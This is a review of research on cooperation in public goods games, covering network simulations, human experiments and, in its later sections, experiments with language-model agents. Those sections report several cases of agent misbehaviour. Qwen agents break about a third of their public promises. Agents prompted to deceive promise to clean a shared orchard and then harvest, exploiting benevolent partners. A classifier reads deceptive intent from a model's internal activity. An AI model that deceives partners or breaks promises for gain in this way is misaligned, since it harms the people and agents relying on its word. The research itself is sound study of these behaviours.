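| 5 | 76 | 0.3 |

At each step, the simulation picks a player i at random, and then picks one of the people i can copy, called j. Player i adopts j's strategy with probability

W = 1 / (1 + exp[(P_i − P_j + τ)/κ])

where P_i and P_j are the two scores, τ is the cost of switching and κ is the amount of noise, both set at 0.1. If j scores 0.5 more than i, then i copies j 98 per cent of the time. If their scores are equal, i copies j 27 per cent of the time, and if j scores 0.5 less, only about once in 400 times.

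### What happens without extra links

When players could copy only their four neighbours, contributors died out if r was below 4.526. At somewhat higher values, contributors and free riders coexisted, and at still higher values free riders died out.

A contributor with a contributing neighbours outscores a free rider with b of them if a + 1 − b is greater than 5/r. For any r between 2.5 and 5, this means that the contributor must have at least one more contributing neighbour than the free rider has. When r = 4.5, just under the threshold of 5, each contributor along a straight border has three contributing neighbours and scores 2.6, while the free rider opposite has one and scores 0.9. If the free rider compares scores with that contributor, he will almost certainly switch. But he then sticks out from the border, with one contributing neighbour and a score of 0.8, while the free riders on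 either side of him have two each and score 1.8. If he compares scores with one of them, he will almost certainly switch back. Contributors therefore have the advantage while the border is straight, but free riders gain it when the border becomes ragged.

When a contributor and a free rider have the same number of contributing neighbours, the free rider earns 1 − r/5 more. The difference is 0.1 at r = 4.5 and zero at r = 5.

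### What extra links do

Huang and colleagues then added up to ten extra people to copy (q = 5). With λ at 0 or 2, the extra links helped contributors when r was high and hurt them when it was low. With λ at 5, where nearly all the extra links were short, they helped contributors over the whole range of r. At all three values of λ, enough extra links could eliminate free riders while the game was still a social dilemma, with r below 5. This took about seven extra people when λ was 0, five when it was 2, and three when it was 5.

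Long links reduce contributions at low r because they break up clusters of contributors. A free rider surrounded by other free riders may copy a successful contributor far away, but contributing does badly in its own neighbourhood. At r = 4.6, a lone contributor there scores −0.08, while each of its neighbours scores 0.92. Pictures of the simulated grid show such stranded contributors, along with clusters that have split into smaller pieces. Huang and colleagues compare the stranded contributors to people who follow others like sheep without asking whether the behaviour suits their own surroundings. They also suggest that stranded contributors might occasionally start a new cluster.

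At high r, the same links help because they make free riders who exploit a cluster more likely to start contributing. With r at 4.9, a lone free rider among contributors scores 3.92, while his four neighbours score 2.92 each. If he can copy only them, he switches to contributing about twice in 100,000 tries. A contributor in the middle of another cluster scores 3.90, and the free rider copies such a contributor 23 per cent of the time.

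Short extra links don't leave contributors isolated, because a link two steps long usually connects a contributor in a cluster to another contributor in the same cluster. The player then sees more evidence that contributing is profitable where he is.

The advantage of local links disappears if players have enough of them. As q increases, all the thresholds approach r = 5, the size of the pool, for every λ. When everyone can copy everyone, the outcome jumps at r = 5 from no contributors to no free riders. Players' strategies then no longer depend on their position, so contributors and free riders have the same number of contributing neighbours on average. Free riders therefore earn 1 − r/5 more than contributors, as in a single well-mixed population, and contributors win only if players get back more from their own contribution than they put in.

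### The dip at medium distances

When r was above about 4.6, contributions rose steadily as the extra links got shorter. At lower r, they barely changed between λ = 0 and λ = 1, dipped at around λ = 2.5, and then rose.

Huang and colleagues attribute the dip to contributors on the border of a cluster, who score less than those inside and are therefore the most likely to switch to free riding. Whether they switch depends on whom their extra links reach. Very short links mostly connect them to members of their own cluster. Very long links connect them to a random sample of the grid, where most free riders at low r are surrounded by other free riders and score zero, so nobody copies them. When λ is about 2.5, the links are about as long as a cluster is wide. A contributor on one border is then more likely to see a free rider on another border of the same cluster, who scores well by exploiting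 it. If the contributor copies that free rider, the cluster shrinks. This effect is weaker at higher r because the clusters are crowded together.

In this model, the distance of the people you copy matters as much as their number, but only when r is between about 4.5 and a little over 5. In that range, m is 0.9 or more and contributing a token costs at most 0.1. Most experiments set m near 0.4. Van den Berg and colleagues' players gave most of their endowment when m was below 0.9, without clusters to protect them.

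### Changing partners, conforming and learning

Later models give simulated players more freedom. In the model from *Cooperation in public goods game on square lattices* (Miszczak, 2025), distance affects both whom players share a pool with and whom they copy. Each player picks partners at random, either from the nearest neighbours or from the whole population. Some players, called roaming agents, keep picking new partners.

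When players had fixed partners chosen from their four nearest neighbours, contributors dominated if the multiplier r was above 3.5. With the eight nearest, r had to be above 4.75. When players could choose anyone, contributions were also harder to sustain if each player had more partners, but a small share of roaming agents helped. At a given multiplier, contributions were higher with 10 per cent of players roaming than with none, but with 40 per cent roaming they rose more slowly than with none. The best share of roaming agents grew with the number of partners but was about the same for populations of 256 and 4,096.

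These results agree with Hauert's finding that fewer partners are better, but they don't test the effect of distance well. If each player picks K partners from the whole population, about K others will also pick that player, so the average player ends up with nearly 2K partners. Moving from local to global choice therefore changes the number of partners as well as their distance. When players on the grid updated their strategies one at a time instead of all at once, roaming also made less difference, and almost none for players with eight neighbours.

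*Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues, 2026) compared three networks of 1,000 players with four neighbours on average. The first was a ring in which each player was linked to the two nearest players on each side. The second was a "small world", made by rewiring 5 per cent of the ring's links at random so that some reached far across it. The third was a scale-free network, in which a few hubs had many links and most players had few. Each player took part in a pool centred on themselves and in one centred on each neighbour.

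When players copied only neighbours who earned more, contributors died out on all three networks at a multiplier of 2 or less. At a multiplier of 3, the ring sometimes ended with no contributors and sometimes with many, while free riders nearly always took over the small-world network. At 4, the outcomes on these two networks were alike again. Just a few distant links hurt contributors at intermediate multipliers, much as in Huang and colleagues' model, though here the links also changed who shared a pool. The researchers tested only whole-number multipliers, so the width of this intermediate range is unclear.

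They then added conformity. Players still took account of the gap in earnings, but were also more likely to copy a neighbour whose strategy was common in their own neighbourhood. Each player had their own weighting of the two motives. On the ring, conformity helped contributors. High earnings no longer kept isolated free riders from switching, because everyone around them was contributing. When conformity was strong, contributors always took over at a multiplier of 3 or more. On the small-world network, conformity made almost no difference to average contributions.

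On the scale-free network, conformity reduced contribution at the multipliers where contributors had been doing well. Hubs play in many pools, so a contributing hub with contributing neighbours earns a lot, and others copy it. A hub would otherwise seldom copy a poorly connected neighbour, but conformity makes it follow the majority around it instead of leading. When conformity was strong, the network ended in full contribution about half the time for any multiplier of 3 or more. It also allowed some contribution at a multiplier of 2 or less, where there was otherwise none, because players hardly paid attention to earnings.

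### Agents that learn to trust or not

Meylahn (2025), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in the All-or-Nothing Public Goods game on Networks*, replaced copying with learning from experience. In each round, the simulation picks one agent to play with all its neighbours. A free rider always gets 1. A contributor gets a prize of varying size if all the others contribute too, and otherwise gets nothing. Each agent keeps an estimate of how likely others are to contribute. After each round, the new estimate is 70 per cent of the old one plus 30 per cent of the share of the others who contributed. The agent then contributes whenever the expected prize is at least 1.

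Meylahn proved that on any connected network, such agents eventually either all contribute or all free ride, permanently. The outcome depends on the number of neighbours. In simulations with 50 agents on a ring, all 500 runs ended with everyone contributing when each agent had two neighbours, compared with 51 per cent of runs when each had four and none when each had six or eight.

Group size matters because an agent has to trust everyone in the group at once. With the prizes Meylahn chose, an agent who thinks each of the others is 50 per cent likely to contribute will contribute 71 per cent of the time in a group of three, 50 per cent in a group of five, and 25 per cent in a group of nine. Agents in small groups contribute more often than they expect others to, so estimates rise, while agents in large groups contribute less often than they expect others to, so estimates fall. A different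 range of prizes would change the group size at which estimates switch from rising to falling.

Real social networks are denser in some places than in others, so Meylahn also scattered the 50 agents at random over a square and linked those within a certain distance. At the shortest linking distance, 48 per cent of runs ended in full contribution and the rest were still undecided after ten million rounds. At the longest, 99 per cent ended in free riding. In the undecided runs, agents trusted each other where links were sparse but not where they were dense. In theory every run eventually reaches full agreement, but this can take so long that the mixed state is what matters in practice.

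Meylahn suggests building large-scale contribution from small, overlapping local groups, without making any group bigger. The model supports this for a game in which one free rider is enough to ruin the outcome. That game is a coordination problem, not a linear public goods game. The number of links in it is also the group size, so it can't show whether extra links would do harm if the groups stayed small.

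### Do people copy neighbours who earn more?

All the models with clusters assume that players copy those who earn more. Grujić and Lenaerts tested this in *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (2020) with 144 people, mostly students in Brussels, in groups of 16 on a four-by-four grid with wrapped edges. For 50 rounds, each person played a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours, making one choice for all four. A player who cooperated gave up 1 point per neighbour, and each neighbour gained 5. Some groups saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, and others saw only the choices.

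People who could see earnings copied neighbours who earned more, and were more likely to do so when the gap was bigger. But this didn't help cooperation, which started at 50 per cent in both conditions and fell to about 30 per cent within ten rounds. Defectors earned clearly more than cooperators throughout, so people who copied success were usually copying defection. In a regression, people who saw earnings even cooperated somewhat less, though the analysis treated thousands of choices by people in only nine groups as independent.

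Grujić and Lenaerts deliberately chose generous payoffs. An earlier theory holds that a network can sustain cooperation if the ratio of benefit to cost is higher than the number of neighbours. Here the ratio was 5 and each player had 4 neighbours. The theory predicted 45 to 60 per cent cooperation, but the players cooperated less than that.

Larger grids gave similar results. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* reports an experiment on a 13-by-13 grid, designed to match Nowak and May's simulations as closely as possible. When the researchers simulated players who had the same payoffs and always copied their best-paid neighbour, cooperation ended either at zero or near 100 per cent, never at the level they saw among people. In another experiment, described in *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), 625 people played on a 25-by-25 grid, and a second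 large group played on a network where some people had many more links than others. Cooperation fell from about 60 to about 35 per cent in both groups. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed 400 players whose neighbours either stayed the same or changed after every round, and again found much less cooperation than the models predict.

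*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) offers an explanation. Many people are "moody" conditional cooperators, who decide based on how many neighbours cooperated in the last round and whether they cooperated themselves. In simulations that mixed such people with steady cooperators and defectors, placing players on a network neither raised nor lowered cooperation compared with having them meet at random.

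### Twenty-four people on five networks

These experiments used the prisoner's dilemma. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) instead used a public goods game, with players recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each game, 24 people played for ten rounds, each linked to five neighbours. Players had 10 points a round, and each point they contributed returned 0.4 points to them and 0.4 to each neighbour. After each round, players saw what their neighbours had contributed.

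The five networks ranged from four separate groups of six, where all of a player's neighbours were linked to each other (a clustering of 1), to a random network with a clustering of 0.09. The other three were made by swapping some of the links between the groups. All five looked the same to a player. Across 23 games, average contributions fell in much the same way on every network, and no difference in any round was statistically significant.

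Suri and Watts ran only three to eight games on each network, so they could have missed a small effect. An earlier experiment by Alessandra Cassar, with 18 players in a prisoner's dilemma, found less cooperation on a small-world network than on a ring or a random network. Suri and Watts point out that most of this gap appeared in the first 20 of 80 rounds and then persisted, so chance differences in how the groups started could explain it.

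Suri and Watts's result is weaker evidence against the simulations than it looks. With m at 0.4, contributors died out on all three of Manfredi and colleagues' networks as long as players cared only about earnings, so the simulations also predict that network shape won't matter at that value. Suri and Watts's players also couldn't see what their neighbours earned, so they couldn't copy the better-paid. The grid experiments with generous payoffs and visible earnings are harder to reconcile with the simulations.

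### Cooperative norms on irregular networks

Every player in Suri and Watts's experiment had the same number of links. Gallo and Yan (2015), in *Efficiency and equilibrium in network games*, studied networks where some players have more links than others. In each of 40 rounds, 234 people each chose an effort between 0 and 100. Effort was costly, but paid off more when a player's neighbours also made an effort. This isn't a public goods game, because a player gains from making some effort even if nobody else does. But a group earns more if everyone makes more effort than is in their own selfish interest, and Gallo and Yan call a habit of doing so a collaborative norm.

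On a circle of nine players, selfish players would choose an effort of 25, and the best choice for the group was 33. People chose 29 on average in the last ten rounds, so they had a cooperative norm, though not the best one. The norm was weaker on a wheel with nine positions, where a hub is linked to everyone else. Players on the rim chose 35, compared with a selfish level of 31 and a group optimum of 66. On irregular networks with 15 and 21 positions, the norm disappeared, and average effort in every position was statistically indistinguishable from the selfish level.

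This is weak evidence that larger groups lose their norms, because only 9 people played on the network of 15 and only 12 on the network of 21. Each network had two matching halves, and a player's choice in one half usually also counted for the matching position in the other. The circle and the network of 15 therefore had the same number of people. The difference between them must come from the irregular shape, or from players having to work out a different effort for each position, since the software moved everyone to a new position every round. The size of the reward can't explain the difference, because the best norm would have raised the group's earnings by 7 per cent on the circle and by 108 per cent on the network of 15.

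People seemed to base their effort on how many links they had and ignore the rest of the network. On the largest network, a player in the central position had two links, but a selfish player there would choose the same effort as someone with one link, because the neighbours were also poorly connected. People in that position instead chose an effort of about 39, close to the 41 that others with two links chose and above the 35 that those with one link chose.

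### How far an example spreads

Suri and Watts tested whether people pass a neighbour's example on to others further away by replacing four of the 24 people in their networks with computer players, without telling the others. In some games these four always contributed everything, and in others nothing. When each person was linked to about one computer player, the other players' contributions rose if the computer players gave everything and fell if they gave nothing. The effect was no stronger in networks with more clustering. People who were linked to each other and also to the same computer player behaved more alike, but this lowered contributions as readily as it raised them.

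Suri and Watts then put the four generous players in two adjacent pairs, so that some people had two of them as neighbours and others were two steps away. People with two generous neighbours gave more than people with none but less than people with one, perhaps because so much generosity made free riding tempting. The example did not spread beyond direct neighbours, as people two steps away gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given when there were no computer players.

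This contradicts an earlier claim by James Fowler and Nicholas Christakis that cooperation spreads through up to three degrees of separation. *Direct and Indirect Influence of Altruistic Behavior in a Social Network* notes that Fowler and Christakis's data came from games in which nobody met the same partner twice, while Suri and Watts's players kept the same neighbours throughout. Suri and Watts argue that "distance" in the earlier games partly measured a person's own past, since each player joined a new group every round. Their own experiment directly tested whether one player's example spreads along fixed links, though it ran for only ten rounds.

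The experiments therefore support mostly the local part of the simulations. People respond to the neighbours they can see, and some copy those who earn more, but nobody has yet shown that this produces the growing clusters of contributors that make copying useful in the models. Huang and colleagues' result about distance remains untested, because none of these experiments let people play with one set of neighbours and copy a different set.

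If people influence only their direct neighbours, anyone paying a few people to set an example should spread them out. When Suri and Watts spread out the four generous computer players, the other 20 people also contributed more. For each point the four added beyond an ordinary player's share, the others added 1.38 extra points on a ring of loosely connected groups, 1.04 in the four separate groups, 1.00 on the random network and 0.80 on the small world.

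## Language-model agents in groups of different sizes

The computer players that Suri and Watts hid among their volunteers followed a fixed rule. In newer experiments the players are language-model agents, programs that choose their actions by querying a large language model such as Claude or GPT. These models learned from a huge amount of human writing, so their agents might contribute the way people do, but they might also keep their money, as theory predicts for selfish players, or do something else. This matters in practice because agents that work for different users can share a resource, such as an online service that slows down for everyone when too many agents use it heavily.

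Most of these experiments use small groups because every agent queries a model in every round, and each query costs money. The models also change quickly, and results for one version may not hold for the next. The ones described here range from GPT-3.5 to models released in 2026.

### Writing a strategy instead of making moves

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoided most of this cost by asking each model for a complete strategy instead of a move in every round. The study, presented in May 2026, used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, which are smaller and cheaper than their makers' best models.

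The prompt explained the game and told the model to write a strategy with either a collective or a selfish attitude, described with synonyms such as "altruistic" or "opportunistic". A second prompt had the same model turn its written strategy into code that takes the history of the game and returns a decision to contribute or not. Willis and colleagues collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game.

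In their public goods game, each player has one unit per round and either contributes it or keeps it. The multiplier is 2 at every group size, so m is 0.5 in a group of 4, about 0.03 in a group of 64 and less than 0.01 in a group of 256. A game lasts 20 rounds. Players can't communicate, and they see only how many players contributed in the previous round.

Willis and colleagues ran each strategy against every possible sequence of contributions by three other players over seven rounds. Claude's collective strategies contributed 68 per cent of the time, GPT's 67 per cent and Gemini's 39 per cent. The selfish strategies contributed 8 to 14 per cent of the time. Most of the collective strategies were conditional. Claude's and GPT's came closest to contributing if at least one of the other three had done so in the previous round, while Gemini's came closest to contributing only if all three had.

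Collective and selfish strategies from the same model were then mixed in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. With Claude and GPT, contributions collapsed when the share of collective strategies was around 40 per cent. Gemini's groups held up best, and did well even when every strategy was selfish.

### What happens when users copy success

In the last step, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude for their assistant. In every generation, each user's assistant plays in four randomly formed groups, drawing its strategy from the set for that model and attitude. Each user then compares earnings with one other random user and may switch to that user's model and attitude. The copying rule has the same form as in Huang and colleagues' model but is much less sensitive to earnings. Earnings are put on a scale from 0 to 1. A user copies someone with equal earnings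 half the time, and a user with the minimum earnings copies someone with the maximum only 73 per cent of the time. A few users also change model or attitude at random.

After 2,000 generations, the outcome depended heavily on whether assistants had played in groups of 4 or 64. The table gives averages over 100 runs. Welfare is the group's total earnings, scaled from 0 (the lowest possible total) to 100 (the highest).

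| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users choosing "collective", groups of 4 (%) | Users choosing "collective", groups of 64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65 | 4 | 40 | 11 |
| Threshold game (half must contribute) | 57 | 23 | 18 | 9 |
| Shared resource that regrows | 91 | 15 | 56 | 19 |

In the public goods game, every contributed unit adds one unit to the group's total earnings, so welfare equals the percentage of players who contribute. Assistants therefore contributed 65 per cent of the time in groups of four and 4 per cent of the time in groups of 64. Contributions fell much less among people in the German laboratories, who contributed about half as much in groups of 100 as in groups of eight with the same multiplier, though they played for ten rounds rather than 2,000 generations.

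Only 40 per cent of users in the groups of four had chosen the collective attitude. Even if their assistants always contributed, the selfish assistants must have contributed at least 40 per cent of the time for the overall contribution rate to reach 65 per cent. Selfish strategies evidently contribute in small groups when it benefits them to keep the others contributing. In groups of 64, by contrast, the overall rate was 4 per cent, lower than the 11 per cent of users who had chosen the collective attitude.

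### Why groups of four protect contributors

Willis and colleagues attribute the difference to chance in how groups form. If 40 per cent of users have the collective attitude, about one in 39 groups of four consists only of such users. Such a group can contribute in every round and earn twice as much as a group of free riders, which gives other users a reason to copy its members. A random group of 64 would almost never consist only of users with the collective attitude.

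Boyd and Richerson's condition gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Suppose every collective strategy contributes until somebody fails to, and every selfish one never contributes. Over 20 rounds with a multiplier of 2, the collective strategies must make up at least about 30 per cent of the population to earn as much as the selfish ones in groups of 4, and about 95 per cent in groups of 64. The estimate is rough because the real strategies are more varied, but it shows why a population that starts out evenly mixed could keep contributing in groups of 4 and not in groups of 64.

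This experiment kept the multiplier fixed, so a contributor lost 0.5 of each unit in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. It did not test larger groups in which m stays at 0.5. Only the mixing test included groups of 256, so the experiment does not show how copying would affect groups of that size. Willis and colleagues also found that the outcome depended on how strongly users respond to earnings, although larger groups still had a greater risk of a poor outcome. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and reluctance to switch, which may influence real users.

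### Size in a game without free riding

Group size can matter even when agents have no conflict of interest. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, August 2026) used a naming game. The software picks two agents at random from a population, and each chooses one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Agents remember their last five encounters. All agents in a population used the same model, which was GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or QwQ-32B.

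Simulating large populations directly would have required too many queries, so Flint and colleagues measured how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory, stored the probabilities and used them to run the simulations. The results closely matched direct runs with the models.

Nearly all populations settled on a single word. In small populations, chance early in the game often decided which word won. As populations grew, the same word won more often, and above a certain size it always won. That size was 2 agents for one combination of model and word pair and about 10,000 for another. The winning word sometimes differed from the one that single agents preferred. For one pair, Llama agents with no history favoured one word, but populations of six or more tended towards the other.

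Agents lose nothing by matching in this game, so it can't show whether contributions would fall in larger groups. But the results do show that tests of a few agents can mispredict what many will do. A test with four Llama agents would have pointed to the wrong word, and a test with 50 agents could have missed a tendency that becomes certain at 10,000. No standard group size makes a test reliable, because the thresholds differed so much between models and even between word pairs.

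### Public and private messages among five agents

The agents in Willis and colleagues' experiment could not talk to each other. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, tested communication in a linear public goods game with five agents, 20 tokens a round and a multiplier of 1.6, which gives an m of 0.32. The prompt told agents to maximise their own earnings. All five agents in a group used the same model. The study is dated August 2026 and its runs took place in June 2026, though some of the six models tested were older.

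Depending on the condition, agents could send no messages, one public message a round, one private message a round to a single other agent, or both. Seyedin and colleagues counted an agent as cooperating in a round if it contributed any tokens. Average cooperation was 59 per cent with no messages, 70 per cent with private messages only, and 92 per cent with public messages, whether or not agents could also send private ones. The table gives the cooperation rate for each model, followed by the average contribution out of 20 tokens.

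| Messages allowed | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 3 | Qwen Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 10.0 | 99.5% / 9.95 | 97% / 9.7 | 55.5% / 5.6 | 4.5% / 0.4 | 0% / 0.0 |
| Private only | 100% / 16.6 | 100% / 10.0 | 98% / 13.5 | 31.5% / 3.3 | 77.5% / 12.2 | 15.5% / 1.22 |
| Public only | 100% / 20.0 | 100% / 12.4 | 100% / 15.1 | 99.5% / 15.0 | 95% / 19.0 | 55.5% / 5.25 |
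| Both | 100% / 19.9 | 100% / 10.0 | 100% / 15.1 | 93% / 18.5 | 95% / 19.0 | 62% / 5.68 |

Contributions show the effect of communication more clearly than cooperation rates do. Averaged over the six models, agents contributed 5.9 tokens without messages, 9.5 with private messages and 14.5 with public ones. Without messages, agents from the three most cooperative models nearly always contributed something, but they gave about half their endowment. With public messages, Claude contributed its whole endowment instead of half, while GPT-4o still contributed close to half.

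A private message here reaches one agent and a public one reaches four, so the comparison is relevant to how many people a player should be able to talk to. But the gap between 9.5 and 14.5 could come from either the number of agents a message reaches or other differences in how public and private messages work. Everyone in the group knows that everyone else has read a public proposal, whereas a private message lets an agent make a different deal with each partner.

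Even when agents could send messages, Qwen agents contributed less than those of any other model. About a third of the promises in their public messages were false, judged by comparing the contribution each agent announced with the one it made. An earlier group of Grok agents that could not send messages had also contributed very little, but Grok agents usually kept their promises once they could communicate.

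Smaller differences in the table are unreliable, partly because Seyedin and colleagues ran only five games per condition. They also ran the silent game as a separate baseline, in which Gemini agents cooperated 96 per cent of the time, compared with 55.5 per cent in the table, and DeepSeek agents 64 per cent, compared with 97. They observed that Gemini agents cooperated less with private messages than in silence, but that drop was 24 points, while Gemini's two silent runs differed by about 40.

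### Managers and mixed groups

Other groups had a manager, one of the five agents, who could see each contribution and spend tokens on fines and rewards. Seyedin and colleagues report that Grok's cooperation rose from 16 to 100 per cent under a manager and Qwen's from 0 to between 56 and 76 per cent, and conclude that enforcement gets defectors to cooperate. But the groups with managers could also send messages, unlike the baseline groups. With messages and no manager, Grok cooperated 95 per cent of the time and Qwen 62 per cent, so most of the improvement seems to come from the messages.

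Groups of five different models, drawn from the six, cooperated 99 to 100 per cent of the time under an elected manager. Without a manager, the mix that left out Qwen cooperated 99.5 per cent of the time, and the others between 80.5 and 90 per cent. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that cooperative agents can contain one defector in a group of five but not two, based on groups of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent, which cooperated 99.5 per cent of the time. The mix of Qwen, Claude, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini also had only one defector, since it left out Grok, but it cooperated only 85.5 per cent of the time. The figure would have been 80 per cent if Qwen had never contributed and the others always had. Whether the others can contain one defector may therefore depend on which models they are, though each of these mixes played only two games.

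### When one agent lies

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (November 2026), Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube looked more closely at lying, using a single small model, Gemma-3-12B. Four agents share an orchard for 30 rounds. In each round, an agent either harvests apples, which it splits with the other harvesters, or cleans up waste and earns nothing. Keeping up with the waste takes two cleaners a round, and if waste builds up, the apples stop growing. The agents don't know how long the game will last, and one action in ten goes wrong by accident.

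The prompt made some agents benevolent and told others to deceive the group for their own gain. A third type maximised its own earnings. In some games, every agent could send a one-sentence message to the whole group each round.

A lone deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 3.76 a round without messages and 7.13 with them, while each benevolent agent's earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38. In 43 per cent of the rounds in which deceivers harvested, they had promised to clean. The benevolent agents responded by cleaning more themselves, which kept the apples growing for the deceiver to take. The group's total earnings rose slightly, from 10.18 to 11.27, so someone looking only at the total would have thought that the messages helped.

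Messages protected benevolent agents from a newcomer that only tried to earn as much as possible. The newcomer earned 1.50 when the group could talk, compared with 4.03 when it could not. But in groups without a deceiver, total earnings were also slightly lower when agents could talk, apparently because they cleaned more than the orchard needed.

The same model gave nearly the opposite result in a two-player prisoner's dilemma. When agents could talk in that game, deceivers died out in simulations based on the agents' earnings. An agent that catches its only partner lying can stop cooperating without hurting anyone else, whereas an agent that stops cleaning in the orchard punishes everyone. The same problem makes reciprocity difficult in groups of people, and messages made it worse in the orchard by giving the free rider an excuse.

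Tirapongprasert and colleagues trained a classifier on the text of deceivers' promises in the prisoner's dilemma, and it did only somewhat better than chance at identifying which ones the agent meant to keep. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity separated the two kinds perfectly, but only 25 of the 1,261 promises it classified were ones the agent had meant to keep.

### Fewer messages and bigger teams

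*CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, June 2026), a set of four simulated teamwork tasks, varies team size (3, 6 or 9 agents) and how much members can say. One of the tasks, DayTrader, is a social dilemma. In each of 30 rounds, an agent can invest privately and double its money, or invest in a group pool that the software triples and splits equally among all members.

A unit in the pool produces 1.5 times as much for the team as a private investment, so the linear game's multiplier is 1.5 at every team size. In a team of three, the investor gets back half as much as from a private investment. That return falls to a quarter in a team of six and a sixth in a team of nine, so m falls from 0.5 to 0.17. From the second round on, the top earner in each round also gets a 90-dollar bonus, which adds to the temptation to free ride. Teams discuss the game every five rounds. In a further condition,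 the researchers limited how often each agent could send a message.

One version of each agent had an ordinary persona. Another also had instructions drawn from research on teamwork, such as to check that others have understood. The table shows the percentage of investments that went to the pool, first for ordinary agents and then for those with the teamwork instructions.

| Model | 3 agents | 3 agents, fewer messages | 6 agents | 9 agents |
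|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61 / 83 | 0 / 5 | 64 / 15 | 0 / 13 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0 / 57 | 0 / 83 | 0 / 0 | 0.4 / 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.5 / 3.7 | 0 / 1.8 | 0 / 1.0 | 0 / 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 / 83 | 0 / 7 | 1.2 / 84 | 0.8 / 64 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that limiting agents to fewer messages reduced cooperation in all four models. Among ordinary agents, however, contributions fell only for Llama and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 had contributed very little to begin with. Ordinary Qwen and Claude agents contributed nothing with or without the limit. Among agents given the teamwork instructions, Llama and Claude nearly stopped contributing under the limit, but Qwen's contributions rose from 57 to 83 per cent.

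Team size had a more consistent effect. With the teamwork instructions, all four models contributed less in teams of nine than in teams of three, although Claude still put 64 per cent of its investments in the pool. Since m fell as the teams grew, this matches how people behave at a fixed multiplier. The table gives no measure of spread, so one unusual conversation could account for some of the larger swings, such as Llama's drop from 64 per cent in teams of six to zero in teams of nine.

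Some teams failed even though their members understood each other. In one run, an agent noted that the others had confirmed they were also investing privately, because they thought the guaranteed doubling was "too reliable to risk on the group pot". As DayTrader teams grew, agents' descriptions of the situation became more alike while cooperation fell. Chen and colleagues found in the logs that agents were converging on private investment. Talking had helped them coordinate on free riding, as it did for the 15 people in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment who used chat to abandon their pool.

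### Do models that reason more contribute less?

The differences between models in these tables are often larger than the effects of size or communication. One suspected cause is training in step-by-step reasoning. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested four ordinary models and three reasoning models, one of which they ran at three levels of reasoning effort. The experiments took place between January and March 2025, with groups of seven agents playing for 15 rounds. Agents had 20 tokens a round and couldn't send messages, and the multiplier was 1.6.

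At the start of each round, each agent joined one of two pools. Members of only one pool could pay to reward or fine each other. Each pool paid out only to its own members, so m was 0.23 if all seven agents chose the same pool and higher if they split up.

Ordinary models contributed on average between 13.7 tokens (GPT-4o) and 18.7 (Llama 3.3 70B), and none of their agents contributed 5 tokens or fewer in any round. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average and free rode in 69 per cent of its decisions, while the larger o1-preview contributed 9.2 and free rode in 51 per cent. In their explanations, agents whose contributions declined often mentioned that they could profit from others' contributions, while cooperative agents wrote about encouraging the group.

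Reasoning effort doesn't explain all the results, though. The average contribution of o3-mini rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. It never free rode at medium effort, but at high effort its agents swung between giving a lot and giving nothing, and they free rode in 30 per cent of decisions. The o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini results come from one run each. The ordinary and reasoning models also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

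When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the multiplier, the endowment, the fines and the wording of the prompt, Llama kept contributing and o1-mini mostly kept free riding. Presenting the game as a story about a community project, with the same payoffs, did reduce o1-mini's free riding from 69 to 46 per cent. Raising the multiplier to 2.5 lowered o1-mini's contributions to 7 per cent of its endowment, although people contribute more when the return is higher. Each of these variations was also run only once, and nobody varied the group size.

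People in the experiment that inspired this one used fines more than rewards to enforce contributions, but the agents used rewards more, whichever model they ran on. GPT-4o agents never fined anyone.

*More capable, less cooperative?*, a 2026 study by Advait Yadav, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut, found that agents can fail to help each other even when they lose nothing by helping. This differs from free riding because the agents don't face a social dilemma, so a higher m wouldn't be enough to solve the problem.

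### Agents on networks designed for people

Two studies placed agents on networks already used in experiments with people. In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to pretend to be human and play a prisoner's dilemma on a ring. Each agent had two, four or six neighbours and made a single choice that applied to all of them. In the original experiment, people on a fixed ring kept cooperating when the ratio of benefit to cost was higher than the number of neighbours.

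The agents didn't follow this pattern. In rings of 25, GPT-3.5 agents cooperated about half the time, regardless of the number of neighbours or the benefit. In groups of eight, people cooperated more with fixed neighbours than with partners who changed every round, while GPT-4 agents cooperated more with changing partners. GPT-3.5 agents also tended to alternate between cooperating and defecting, which people don't do. These are early models, and Han and colleagues ran each setting only five times.

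Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, recreated the 625-person grid experiment and its companion, in which 604 people played on a network with unequal numbers of links. They tested nine models with freely downloadable weights on the grid, and cooperation varied widely. Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so they used it for the rest of the study.

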